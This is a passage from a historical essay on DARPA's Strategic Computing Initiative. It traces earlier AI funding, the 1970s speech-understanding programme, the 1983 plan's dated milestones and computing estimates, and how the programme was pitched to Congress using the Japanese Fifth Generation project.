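# The Strategic Computing Initiative and how governments set expectations for artificial intelligence

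## Government money for machine intelligence before 1981

The Strategic Computing Initiative was a US government research programme in computer chips, computer architecture and artificial intelligence (AI). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran it from 1983 to 1993 and spent about $1 billion on it. Its planners promised Congress machine intelligence within ten years, meaning computers that could see, understand speech, plan and reason. They also set dates for the steps towards it. The programme missed that goal but met several smaller ones. Governments now set dated targets for AI again, and Strategic Computing is one of the few cases old enough to have a full history.

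By 1981 DARPA had funded AI research for almost twenty years. Its directors had disagreed sharply about how to do so, and the agency had already tried once to hold AI researchers to numerical targets.

### DARPA, IPTO and Congress

The Defense Department set up ARPA in 1958 to pay for research too risky for the armed services to fund themselves, and renamed it DARPA (the D is for "Defense") in 1972. The agency has no laboratories of its own; universities and companies do the work under contract. In 1962 it opened the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which soon became a main source of money for computing research in the United States and the main source for AI.

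Programme managers choose which research to fund. Most come from the research community, stay a few years and go back to it. A manager follows a field, decides which problem looks ready to be solved, finds people who might solve it and writes up the case for the director's signature. Contracting offices elsewhere handle the paperwork, so IPTO could run with a director, a few managers and one or two secretaries. It often approved proposals in weeks, while other agencies took months or years. Once the work is funded, the manager keeps in touch with the researchers and moves money from weak projects to strong ones.

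Congress makes two separate decisions about the agency's money each year. The armed services committees of the House and Senate write an authorisation bill, which approves programmes and sets ceilings on their funding. The appropriations committees write another bill, which provides the cash. Either set of committees can cut a request or attach conditions, and the agency has to make its case again the following year. The budget also labels defence research by stage, from "6.1" for research and "6.2" for exploratory development up to engineering. In the 1960s all of IPTO's money was 6.1. Work labelled 6.2 can get more money, but people are also more likely to ask what it will produce.

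### Trust and its critics

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had moved into computing, directed IPTO from 1962 to 1964. He set its style by giving generous contracts to first-class groups at a few universities and letting the researchers pick their problems. MIT's Project MAC, mainly an effort to let many people share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at what became Carnegie Mellon University, recalled that his group described its plans to the agency only in general terms and then did what the group thought right.

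Funding AI without a detailed specification was defensible, since nobody could have written a sensible one in 1963, and steady money trained the graduate students who later staffed the field. But a handful of places (MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford) took most of the funds, so their preferences shaped the whole field. The people giving out the money were also close to the people getting it. Licklider apparently reviewed the Project MAC proposal without outside advice, and he later went to MIT to direct the project. Few computer scientists complained, since the same office had backed time-sharing, computer graphics and the ARPANET (the forerunner of the internet), all of which produced useful results sooner than AI did.

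In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), convened by the National Academy of Sciences and led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The committee saw no early prospect of useful machine translation. US funding for the field ended with the report, according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*.

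Britain also reassessed its support for AI in 1973. Its science research council had asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, to survey the field. He was sceptical of most of it, especially robotics, and credited the successes he found to older disciplines rather than to AI. The council then withdrew support from AI at all but a few British universities. The survey also had influence in the United States. According to the National Research Council, the US Defense Department set up its own panel, which raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money from robotics to work with a stated military purpose. This hurt SRI, a California institute that had committed itself heavily to robots.

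Congress also pushed for practical research. The Mansfield amendment of 1969 restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct and apparent military use. Congress repealed it within about a year, but the department kept the habits it had formed. Larry Roberts, IPTO's director at the time, later said that his office stressed possible impact over theory in its submissions to Congress on AI. I think the more lasting effect was that managers learned to describe open-ended research as if it would lead to a product.

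### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer from the electronics company RCA, became DARPA's director in 1975 and stayed until 1977. He thought the agency had turned into a second National Science Foundation, the civilian body that pays for basic research. He put six questions to anyone who wanted his signature:

- What can current practice not do?
- Where does the technology stand today?
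- What is new in the proposal?
- How would anyone measure success?
- What are the milestones, and what are the "mid-term exams"?
- How will the director be able to tell that the work is progressing?

The version that DARPA circulates today adds questions about cost, duration, risk and who would care if the work succeeded.

Heilmeier recalled that a delegation of AI researchers told him his job was to get money to good people and ask no questions. He called that irresponsible. He read the proposals himself, sent many back because they lacked concrete deliverables, and concluded that the researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". Licklider, who had returned to run IPTO in 1974, left in 1975. Basic research fell from about 60% of IPTO's funding at the start of the 1970s to 42% in the 1980 budget, with applied work making up the rest.

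The questions favour work for which a measure of success already exists, though each is hard to object to on its own. In 1975 much of AI, with the exception of speech, had no such measure.

### The speech programme of 1971–1976

Roberts had started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971, four years before Heilmeier arrived. Pierce had followed his translation review with a sceptical article on speech recognition in 1969, and a National Academy of Sciences committee advised against the programme. Roberts wanted a machine that could understand a vocabulary of 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words under easy conditions. He committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to continue for another five.

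The advisers' specification was unusually exact for its time. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues reprint it in full in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. The system had to accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers of general American English, in a quiet room with a good microphone and slight tuning for each speaker. It could use an artificial grammar and a narrow task. It had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and run in a few times real time on a computer that executed 100 million instructions per second. The system was due in 1976 "with a moderate chance of success", an estimate of the odds that targets seldom include.

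Five main contractors took part, and four systems reached the final comparison. The best was Harpy, from Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon. Bruce Lowerre designed it after working out which design choices had mattered in two earlier programs from the same laboratory, as he explains in *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976).

Harpy did most of its thinking in advance. A separate program took the grammar and turned it into a network in which every route from start to finish was a permitted sentence. It then replaced each word with a small graph of the ways people pronounce it, and adjusted the joins, since sounds change where words meet. For the 1,011-word task the result had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours of computer time to compile. To recognise a sentence, Harpy cut the sound into short segments and looked for the route that fitted them best. If $m_i(n)$ is how well segment $i$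 matches node $n$, then the best score for any route that reaches $n$ at that segment is

$$S_i(n) = m_i(n) + \max_{p} S_{i-1}(p)$$

where $p$ runs over the nodes that lead to $n$. After each segment Harpy dropped every route whose score fell more than a fixed amount below the leader's. This is beam search. When one route was clearly ahead, few others survived and the program ran fast; when the sound was ambiguous it kept more of them and slowed down. It typically had to examine only about 3% of the network.

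The final results below come from the comparison that Erman and colleagues reproduce. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows at each point in a sentence, so a higher figure generally means a harder task.

| | 1971 target | Harpy | Hearsay-II | HWIM | SDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | – | Carnegie Mellon | Carnegie Mellon | Bolt, Beranek and Newman | System Development Corporation |
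| Speakers | "many" | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Test sentences | not set | 184 | 22 | 124 | 54 |
| Vocabulary (words) | 1,000 | 1,011 | 1,011 | 1,097 | 1,000 |
| Branching factor | not set | 33 | 33 and 46 | 196 | 105 |
| Errors of meaning | under 10% | 5% | 9% and 26% | 56% | 76% |
| Million instructions per second of speech | about 300 | 28 | 85 | 500 | 92 |

Harpy made half as many errors as the programme allowed and used a tenth of the computing. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy wrote that the programme's five-year prediction was one of the few in AI to come true on time and within budget. DARPA still ended the programme without funding the second five years.

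The National Research Council attributes the drastic cut in DARPA's speech funding to a dispute over the tests. Nobody had settled at the outset exactly how DARPA would measure the systems, and when the results came in, some researchers and some of DARPA's own managers thought the programme had failed. Heilmeier justified the cut by saying that the work had missed its benchmarks.

I think Harpy did meet the target as written, if five speakers count as "many". But as the table shows, the specification put no number on the difficulty of the language, and each developer picked its own task. The Carnegie Mellon systems searched for documents, while HWIM answered questions about travel budgets with about six times as many possible words at each point. HWIM's 56% and Harpy's 5% are therefore not directly comparable, and Erman and colleagues concede that no agreed method existed for correcting for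 the difference. Harpy could also recognise only sentences that its designers had compiled into the network beforehand. The specification explicitly allowed this, but it could still disappoint a manager who had hoped for a machine that understands speech. When DARPA returned to speech research in 1984, its managers and researchers agreed on the tests first.

Work on voice technology continued after the programme ended. At a symposium in December 1977, the Navy's Mike Curran counted more than a dozen government agencies supporting voice projects and said that total spending was rising, with a shift from research towards development (Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977, *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application*). Dragon, one of the two programs that Lowerre had studied, used a statistical method that its author, James Baker, later took into a company of the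 same name. The company introduced its first general-purpose dictation program, which needed a pause between words, in 1990 and one for continuous speech in 1997, so a test in 1976 could not have credited the programme with either.

### What looked ready by 1980

Robert Kahn, who took over IPTO in 1979 and went on to conceive Strategic Computing, had two particular reasons to think AI's prospects had improved. One was the expert system, a program that reasons with if-then rules taken from human specialists. A toy version for a truck that will not start might hold three rules:

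1. If the engine does not turn and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and it is less than a year old, then suspect the charging system.
3. If the charging system is suspect and the drive belt is loose, then tighten the belt.

A mechanic types in four facts: the engine does not turn, the lights are dim, the battery is new and the belt is loose. The first rule fires and adds a conclusion to the list of facts. That conclusion lets the second rule fire, which lets the third fire, and the program recommends tightening the belt. It can also print the chain of rules as its explanation. The part that applies the rules contains no information about trucks, so the same program could give advice on another subject with a different set of rules.

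Real systems had far more rules than the toy example. DENDRAL, begun at Stanford in 1965, worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements and rivalled expert chemists on some classes of compound. MYCIN, begun there in 1972, helped doctors diagnose blood infections, and its builders kept the rules separate from the reasoning program in the way just described. These were the first AI programs that looked like something a company or an army might buy. But they could go wrong in cases their rules didn't cover, as the toy example does. A corroded cable also dims the headlights, but no rule mentions cables, so the program concludes that the battery is at fault and gives no indication of uncertainty. Adding a rule about cables fixes that case but not the others that nobody has thought of.

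Kahn's other reason was hardware. Nearly all computers then followed a design from the 1940s in which one processor fetches an instruction or data from memory, works on it, stores the result and fetches the next. Engineers had made this cycle very fast, but signals take time to cross a wire, and packing the parts closer together made them harder to cool. Vision and speech need enormous numbers of these cycles. If a camera produced ten pictures a second, each with 250,000 points, a program that needed only 100 operations per point would have to perform 250 million operations a second. A capable machine of the late 1970s managed about 20 million. Harpy, which handled only 1,000 words and a toy grammar, needed 28 million instructions for each second of speech, so such a machine would have taken longer to process the speech than the speaker took to talk.

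The obvious remedy was to split the problem among many processors working at once. There was some evidence that this would work, since Reddy reported that a colleague had a version of Harpy running faster than real time, on several tasks, on an experimental Carnegie Mellon computer with multiple processors. But IPTO had already paid for one large parallel machine, the ILLIAC IV, completed in 1972. It had been very expensive to build and debug, and programmers found it very hard to use.

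## The ten-year plan and its dated promises, 1981–1983

Kahn wanted to build new parallel machines, learn how to program them and use them for AI, which would take far more money than IPTO had. His chance came when Robert Cooper, who meant to stay exactly four years, became DARPA's director in July 1981. Cooper was an electrical engineer who had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and he thought too much of DARPA's computing money ended in paper studies at universities. NASA spent 80% or more of its budget in industry, while DARPA spent about half. Cooper also knew how slowly the government bought computers. At Goddard in 1977 he had approved a parallel machine within a week of hearing the idea, but NASA didn't take delivery of it until May 1983.

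When Cooper asked his staff for new ideas, Kahn proposed a large expansion of computing research. Cooper and Kahn first toured the country to test the idea. University researchers liked it, and some were already worried about a rival programme that Japan had announced in October 1981. Companies showed little interest. Cooper then asked Kahn for a written proposal, which went through three main versions in thirteen months. Roland and Shiman (2002) follow the proposal through its drafts in *Strategic Computing*, using DARPA's papers and interviews with participants.

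### From Kahn's draft to the published plan

Kahn finished the first version of the plan in September 1982. He asked for $15–30 million in the first year, rising to $225 million in the sixth, for a total of $648–730 million on top of what DARPA already spent on computing. The money would go to three fields he considered ripe for development: chips, fast parallel machines and AI. Under AI he listed sixteen capabilities in order of readiness. Work on shared databases and plain-English interfaces would start first, speech understanding would follow about a year later, and image understanding would come last. He called these capabilities "generic applications", meaning software that many users could adapt to their own needs. He mentioned some military systems that might use such software, such as an assistant for pilots, but he expected only one or two of them to make much progress within the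 six years.

This wasn't enough for Cooper. He had sounded out some members of Congress and their aides, who told him that a request of this size needed a clear and forceful case. He sent Kahn back to write one that included military uses.

The second version, "Strategic Computing and Survivability", followed in May 1983. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, kept an April manuscript titled *DARPA Program in Strategic Computing and Survivability* (1983) with his papers from a meeting of DARPA contractors, so something close to the May version was already circulating by then. The programme would now run for ten years in two phases, the second concentrating on three military systems: a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and a driverless underwater vehicle. The first phase would cost $689 million, including $130.5 million (19%) for applications. Kahn now described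 the work as engineering development, with only 25–30% of the money going to universities.

According to Roland and Shiman, he also promised progress by orders of magnitude, or clear measurable goals, in all eleven areas of computer architecture that he listed. Machines that processed logical rules, for example, would go from 10,000 inferences a second to 100,000 by 1986 and 100 million by 1990. His targets for AI were just as specific but had no dates. One was to identify military equipment from a mile away with 90% accuracy.

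In September 1983 Kahn went into hospital for an operation, and Cooper gave the plan to Lynn Conway. She had come to DARPA a month earlier from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where she had helped develop a standard way of designing chips and had co-written the main textbook on it. Conway took a small team to a contractor's offices in Virginia and rewrote the plan from scratch. Kahn had already reduced the list of AI capabilities from sixteen to twelve, and the team cut it to four: vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. They also gave the military applications much more prominence.

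When Kahn came back to the text, he found it "punchy" and "inflammatory", and it still had no dates. He agreed to supply them on condition that nobody's name appeared on the plan, and he asked specialists around the country what their fields could achieve in five or ten years with enough money. He told them to be ambitious without promising the impossible. The resulting charts are dated 18 October 1983, and DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) appeared ten days later.

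Most of the specialists belonged to the research community that DARPA already funded, so the forecasts came largely from people who would be paid to produce the results. Researchers in that position may promise a lot to get a programme approved, or be cautious because they expect to be held to their promises. The speech advisers of 1971 had been cautious and rejected a vocabulary of 10,000 words, but the 1983 plan included the same figure, with a date of 1992.

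The underwater vehicle had meanwhile become a land vehicle, which DARPA had reason to know was the harder choice. A Defense Science Board panel led by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg met at DARPA's headquarters in June and July to look for military uses for the new computers. According to the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Supercomputer Applications Meeting Minutes* (1983), the panel agreed in July that the ground was the most difficult place for a driverless vehicle. Underwater it would have few obstacles and plenty of time for computation, while on land it could hit a tree or fall into a ditch during the simplest manoeuvre. The difficulty was part of the attraction, because the planners wanted applications that would make heavy demands on the research. They also wanted all three armed services involved, and the change gave the Army, the Air Force and the Navy one application each.

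### Push and pull

Kahn and Cooper both believed the programme was worthwhile and would lead to military uses. They disagreed about whether anyone could name those uses in advance.

Kahn's approach was technology push. He believed that if DARPA paid for better chips, machines and AI software, people would find uses for them, including some that nobody had thought of. IPTO's history supported this view, since time-sharing and the ARPANET had both grown out of loosely specified research. He liked to compare the work to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who crossed the American West in 1804–1806. If they could have described beforehand what they would find, there would have been no reason to send them. But the comparison supports less than Kahn wanted, because Lewis and Clark had a destination, the Pacific coast, and it was obvious when they had reached it.

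Cooper favoured application pull, which meant choosing a demanding product, working out what it needed, and directing the research to supply it. He wanted measures of success and dates for intermediate steps. He also had to explain why the programme should cost $600 million and not $700 million, and how Congress could tell whether the work was on course. Heilmeier had asked much the same questions in 1975. Application pull also had a technical advantage, because a laboratory program that works on ten examples may fail on ten thousand, and an application of realistic size would expose the problem early.

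Kahn and his colleagues thought Cooper was importing the methods of the Apollo moon programme. Apollo's engineers already understood the physics and most of the technology, so they could set dated steps by working backwards from the landing. Nobody knew how to make a machine understand what it saw, so a date for doing it was closer to a guess. Such a date could still be useful, because a sponsor with no dates has trouble distinguishing slow progress from none. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* concludes from the later work that both men had good points. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what a manager should do when the two approaches call for different decisions.

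The plan left this open as well, and its two main diagrams show why. One was a pyramid. In the published version, shared networks, computers and chip-making services formed the base. Above them came chips, then machine architectures, then the AI functions, then the three applications, and at the top the goal of "a broad base of machine intelligence technology". The other was a timeline, on which the same activities fed into a series of demonstrations.

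Suppose that in 1987 a vision laboratory had found a promising way to recognise objects from any angle, but the method would not help a vehicle to stay on the road the following summer. A manager who followed the pyramid would fund the work because it strengthened the base, while one who followed the timeline would move the researchers to road-following because a demonstration was due. Either could cite the plan. Roland and Shiman regard the two diagrams as showing incompatible programmes. That is true once money or time runs short, but it may be too strong for a year in which everything goes well and the same work advances both vision research and the vehicle.

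They also point out a gap in the logic of pull. Developers had to start designing an application years before the new chips, machines and AI software existed. If they designed around the promised technology, one late result could stop the whole project. If they used parts they could already buy, the application would no longer pull the research along. Conway's team described panels, working groups and progress reviews, but not how managers should choose between these approaches.

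### What the three applications had to do

The Autonomous Land Vehicle was to be a scout. It would cross up to 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, with nobody aboard or steering. It would plan a route from a digital map, revise it along the way, avoid obstacles and work out its position from landmarks. On arrival it would look for targets and report what it found.

DARPA estimated that the vehicle's navigation alone would take an expert system of 6,500 rules running at 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems averaged about 2,000 rules and ran at 50–100 a second. Vision was a much bigger problem. The vehicle would have to find road edges, judge the size and position of moving obstacles, and classify objects in open country and forest while driving. The planners estimated that this would take 10–100 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional computers managed 30–40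 million. The computers also had to fit into 6–15 cubic feet, weigh less than 200–500 pounds and use less than a kilowatt.

The Pilot's Associate would take over routine work in a fighter cockpit and help with some of the other tasks. It would watch for early signs of a malfunction, keep track of the mission plan, advise on tactics and talk with the pilot. Each pilot would train his own, and might tell it, for instance, to reset the controls to his preferred sensitivity if the wing was damaged. The planners listed nine bodies of knowledge it would need, including tactics, geography and enemy aircraft, and said these would be much larger than any yet built. Monitoring the power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone could take several thousand rules, processed at perhaps 100 times the current speed. The microphone would have to cope with noise of up to 115 decibels and with changes in the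 pilot's voice under stress and acceleration.

For the Navy, DARPA promised a battle management system for the commander of an aircraft carrier group. It would display the positions of friendly and enemy forces and suggest and rank the enemy's possible intentions. It would then propose courses of action, simulate each one, explain the likely results and write the operation plan for the one the commander chose. After each phase of the battle, it would correct its own rules based on what had happened. The system would need about 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second, plus another billion instructions a second for understanding English.

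There was reason to doubt that faster computers would be enough for this. The Defense Science Board panel put the practical limit at about 1,500 rules, lower than DARPA's figure for an average system, and suggested that the real obstacle in future might be getting rules out of experts. The planners wrote that collecting and encoding expert knowledge took more time than any other part of building an expert system, and they made it a main topic of their research, which aimed at 30,000 rules. But they had no figure for how quickly people could write rules, or for how often a large set of rules would give a wrong answer.

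### The dated objectives

The planners published a short list of objectives for each of three of the four AI functions, dated by US fiscal year, which starts the previous October. The list for the fourth, expert systems, was in the charts at the back of the plan.

| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognise simple terrain and crude objects | 100 separate words, one known speaker, severe noise, moderate stress | Handle commands, data and queries, for example to a database |
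| 1988 | Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | Sentences from 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker, low noise and stress, moderate limits on grammar | Understand paragraph-length intelligence reports on one subject |
| 1989 | – | Connected speech, 200 words, any speaker, severe noise, high stress, strict grammar | – |
| 1990 | Match landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | – | Hold a conversation with a user while helping to plan a task |
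| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment | Sentences from 10,000 words, any speaker, moderate noise, low stress, natural grammar | – |
| 1993 | – | – | Help several users to plan, drawing on streams of text that it can analyse and explain |

The speech objectives are the most precise, since they fix the vocabulary, the speaker and the conditions for each date. But the 1983 list contains no error rate, whereas the 1971 specification had allowed misunderstandings in fewer than 10% of sentences. A program that recognised a 1,000-word vocabulary but got half the sentences wrong would arguably have met the 1988 objective. "Moderate" and "strict" limits on grammar also left open how many words the program had to choose between at each point, which had made Harpy and HWIM so hard to compare.

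The vision objectives contain no numbers. They do not specify how crude a "crude object" is or how many such objects the program must recognise. The natural-language objectives are similar, although elsewhere the plan sets one firm figure, requiring the system that read text to classify it, pick out the key events and retrieve them on request with at least 95% accuracy.

Adding dates could also make a target smaller. In May, Kahn had promised a 500-word vocabulary in very noisy places, without giving a date. In October, the specialists set a 1989 target for recognizing connected speech in severe noise, but with a vocabulary of only 200 words.

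Much of the hardest work was scheduled for the last two years. The battle management system needed both the 10,000-word speech recogniser due in 1992 and the language system due in 1993. The programme would finish in 1993, so a delay of even one year in either would leave the battle management system without a part it needed.

### Scaling up from the laboratory

The planners set most of the computing requirements by taking a laboratory program and estimating how much faster it would have to run. In one case they described in detail, a university had built a small rover that found its way down a corridor by looking for obstacles. It stopped after each metre to analyse the scene again, which took 15 minutes of computing.

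A vehicle that moves at $v$ metres per second has only $1/v$ seconds for each metre. To keep up, its computer has to be faster than the rover's by a factor of

$$\frac{900}{1/v} = 900\,v$$

At walking pace, about 5 km/h or 1.39 metres per second, the factor is 1,250, which is consistent with the planners' estimate of three orders of magnitude. At the vehicle's top speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, it is 15,000.

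Both results depend on the assumption that a metre of countryside takes no more computing than a metre of corridor. A corridor has flat floors, straight walls and steady light, and the rover only had to avoid obstacles. The vehicle would have to deal with shadows, bushes and slopes while it looked for landmarks and targets. It would also need to see further ahead, because it could not stop within a metre. So 15,000 is better read as a minimum, unless someone found a more efficient vision method.

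The plan contains two estimates of the computing speed the vehicle's vision would need. The chapter on applications puts it at 10–100 billion instructions a second, and the chapter on vision, eleven pages later, at 1 trillion operations a second, which is 10 to 100 times as much. The planners tied the larger figure to the vehicle's "long-range objectives", so it may cover more demanding tasks, but they didn't explain the difference.

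The rover provides a rough check. Dividing 10–100 billion by 15,000 implies that the original computer ran at about 0.7–7 million instructions a second. This is plausible for a laboratory machine of the time, since DARPA rated the specialised computers AI researchers used at a little over 1 million. The lower estimate is therefore about what results from speeding up the corridor program and changing nothing else. The higher estimate leaves some room for harder scenes.

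The digitised text of the plan is also inconsistent about the gap between the machines of 1983 and the requirement. The vision chapter calls for an improvement by a factor of $10^6$, but the same paragraph puts affordable machines at just under 100 million operations a second, and reaching the required 1 trillion would take a factor of only a little over $10^4$. The archive's copy is poor, so the exponent could be a scanning error. It could also be a slip by the planners, or a comparison with the slower AI machines, for which a factor of a million would be about right.

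In June 1983 other experts told the Defense Science Board panel that the best existing computers should be able to move a driverless vehicle at about 1 mile per hour, 400 times as fast as the rover. Reaching 60 km/h would then take only a 37-fold increase in speed. In May the panel had heard that a program for interpreting photographs of ports took about 10 hours and needed to be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, and that future war games might need 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the power of a Cray-1, then a leading supercomputer. Estimates this far apart can justify a programme to build much faster machines, but they are a weak basis for predicting what a machine would be able to see in 1990.

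### The machines and the money

Conventional computers could not close a gap of $10^4$. DARPA expected the underlying circuits to speed them up by at most 20–30% a year, which compounds to between 6 and 14 times over a decade. The remaining factor of about 700 to 1,600 had to come from many processors working at once and from hardware built for particular jobs. The planners set out to develop three kinds of machine:

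- Signal processors would turn raw data from cameras, radar and microphones into something more useful. Data would pass through a grid of simple processors, each doing one small step. The target was 1 billion operations a second by 1986 and 1 trillion by the end of the decade, the same as in Kahn's draft of May.
- Symbolic processors would run the reasoning programs, most of which researchers wrote in a language called LISP. Conventional methods might make the existing LISP machines about 50 times faster. Parallel designs might gain as much as 10,000 times on some problems.
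- Multi-function machines would have 1,000 general-purpose processors. DARPA would pay for six to eight prototypes, run the same test programs on all of them and develop the best two or three.

The third of these included a sensible test. The planners wrote that knowing 100 processors could solve a problem 50 times as fast as one processor mattered more than knowing a prototype's top speed. A machine that passed could be made faster later with better parts and more processors.

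Whether AI programs could use such machines was less certain. George Heilmeier, who had left DARPA, told the Defense Science Board panel in June that the most significant problem with parallel machines was dividing programs up to fit them. In August Tom Binford, a vision researcher at Stanford, explained to the panel that the early stages of vision, such as finding edges, were easy to split up because they do the same thing to every part of the picture. But nobody yet knew how best to split up the later stages, he said, in which a program decides that a set of edges is a tree. A signal processor that reached a trillion operations a second could therefore still leave much of the vehicle's vision problem unsolved.

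The budget covered only the first three years in detail.

| $ million | FY1984 | FY1985 | FY1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Technology base | 26 | 50 | 83 |
| Infrastructure | 16 | 27 | 36 |
| Programme support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 |

Applications would receive $48 million of the $295 million, or 16%, even though the plan said their needs should direct the rest of the work. So Cooper's argument shaped the plan's wording, but most of the early money went where Kahn wanted it. The planners expected spending on applications to rise rapidly in the late 1980s and peak near the end of the programme.

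The five-year total is $600 million in the summary and $500 million in the chapter on management. The $600 million figure fits better because it would leave about $150 million for each of the last two years, which matches the planners' estimate of annual spending around the peak. The $500 million figure would leave about $100 million a year, which would imply a cut just as the work was supposed to be expanding. The planners reached $150 million by assuming that the programme needed about ten research communities and five to ten more for applications, each with at least 100 professionals, because earlier advances such as time-sharing had taken groups of about that size.

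### The qualifications

The planners qualified these promises. The budget table lists only "TBD" (to be determined) for 1987 and 1988, with a note that funding would depend on progress. The planners reserved the right to change the applications, and mentioned that an underwater vehicle might be a better choice than one on land. They warned that rules per second were "for comparison purposes only", because later rules would be more complicated than those of 1983. They also wrote that the timelines were "not a closed system 'PERT' chart". PERT was a method the Navy had developed for its Polaris submarines, in which managers list every task, how long it will take and which others must come first. DARPA's charts were supposed to leave room for unpredicted discoveries.

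These passages still reflect Kahn's view of research and were reasonable for work of this kind, but they applied to the programme as a whole and did not distinguish likely objectives from unlikely ones. The plan listed a system that recognised 100 words for one speaker in the same way as a system that carried out reconnaissance by itself. Each had a year beside it but, unlike the speech target of 1971, no estimate of its chance of success.

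## How the plan was sold to Congress and who objected, 1983–1985

Conway had many copies of the plan bound in hard covers, an unusual expense for an office that normally circulated typescript. She, Kahn and Cooper had to persuade researchers to do the work, the armed services to want the results and Congress to pay. They made the same arguments to all three (better computing, new military systems, a lead over Japan) but changed the emphasis for each. Peter Denning, a past president of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, thought DARPA really wanted to rebuild university computing. In his view, fear of foreign competition would sell the research, and visions of new defence systems would win the Pentagon's support.

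Researchers were the easiest to persuade. In Washington an "initiative" meant new money, and DARPA added Strategic Computing to its existing computing budget instead of cutting grants to fund it. The sums were large for the field. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* (1985), put all federal spending on computer architecture research at $17.6 million in 1982. DARPA planned to spend $26 million on the programme's technology base in its first year, although that also had to cover chips and AI.

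When DARPA's managers spoke to researchers, they put the technology base first and military products last. The researchers welcomed the money but doubted the claims. Dwight Davis, editor of the magazine *High Technology*, wrote that the applications posed "staggering technical challenges". But most commentators treated any exaggeration as DARPA's problem and worried more that most of the money would go to the usual few universities. Cooper promised competitive bidding. Start-ups such as Thinking Machines, which built parallel computers, did win contracts, as did the aerospace company Martin Marietta. Few researchers seem to have asked how a public failure would affect AI as a whole, even though sponsors had already abandoned machine translation in 1966 and speech recognition ten years later.

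Cooper led with the applications when he pitched the plan to the armed services. An admiral was unlikely to ask for a machine with 1,000 processors, but might well want help fighting several targets at once. DARPA also had a good reputation in the Pentagon, and its request didn't obviously come out of anyone else's budget.

### Japan as an argument

In April 1983, well before he had a finished plan, Cooper asked the House Armed Services Committee for $50 million to start the programme. Anthony Battista, a leading member of the committee's staff, complained that DARPA and the Reagan administration seemed indifferent to the threat from Japan. He said the Japanese had already beaten American carmakers and were now "invading our microelectronics industry in Silicon Valley". He urged Cooper to spend "a substantially higher" amount than he had requested.

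Much of the alarm concerned the Fifth Generation project, the AI programme that Japan had announced in 1981. Feigenbaum, the expert-systems pioneer, had visited Japan and written a book about the project with Pamela McCorduck, in which they warned that the United States was about to lose AI to the Japanese. He repeated the warning at hearings on 29 and 30 June 1983, published in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Japanese technological advances and possible United States responses using research joint ventures* (1984). He told the members that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing" and that DARPA was one of the institutions that could respond to Japan.

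Feigenbaum knew the subject as well as anyone, but he was not a neutral witness. DARPA had funded his work for years, and he had helped found two expert-systems companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, that later won contracts from the programme. Some colleagues called him "chicken little". His testimony may also have mattered less to Strategic Computing than its fame suggests. He gave it two months after Battista had asked for more spending, to a committee that authorised the National Science Foundation's budget but not DARPA's. For fiscal 1985 the committee approved $40 million for the foundation's supercomputing programme, twice the administration's request.

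Cooper and Kahn had also been to Japan and came back unworried, because they thought the Japanese were far behind in computers and AI and had chosen the wrong approach. Cooper still used the threat of Japanese competition to argue for the plan. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said in a 1994 interview, adding that he had done so "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress. He also said he had gone to Japan to collect material for this argument.

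By 1994 the Fifth Generation project had ended in disappointment, so Cooper may have remembered himself as more sceptical than he was. But Paul Losleben, a DARPA programme manager, said separately that Strategic Computing would never have happened without the Japanese project. The agency's supporters did not admit this at the time. Joshua Lederberg's Defense Science Board task force wrote in *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) that the military programmes were "not knee-jerk responses" to Japan. That was fair to Kahn, who had his own technical reasons for wanting the research, but Cooper had used the Japanese project to get the money.

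Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983, the day Congress passed it. The published milestones can have played only a limited part in winning the money. Congress had already approved the programme, presumably in the authorisation bill, by 11 October, a week before the date on the milestone charts. Members could have seen the targets for faster machines in the May draft, and the full plan came out before the December vote. But Battista offered extra money before either the draft or the full plan appeared.

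By March 1984, Cooper had returned to the House Armed Services Committee to ask for $95 million for the second year, the sum in the plan. Newman (1984) posted a trade newspaper's report of his testimony to an online AI forum as *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*. Cooper told the committee that the new computers would understand connected speech in natural English sentences and see images from television cameras. He said the balance of military power "could well depend" on applying "superintelligent computers" to advanced weapons. The newspaper's report does not mention the 1992 date or the conditions that the plan attached to understanding such speech, though Cooper may have mentioned them in his testimony.

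### Dissent on the Defense Science Board

Lederberg's task force was supposed to report by October 1983, in time for Congress's decision. It finished in December 1984, a year after the appropriation. It was not entirely independent, since Cooper sponsored it and a DARPA programme manager was its executive secretary.

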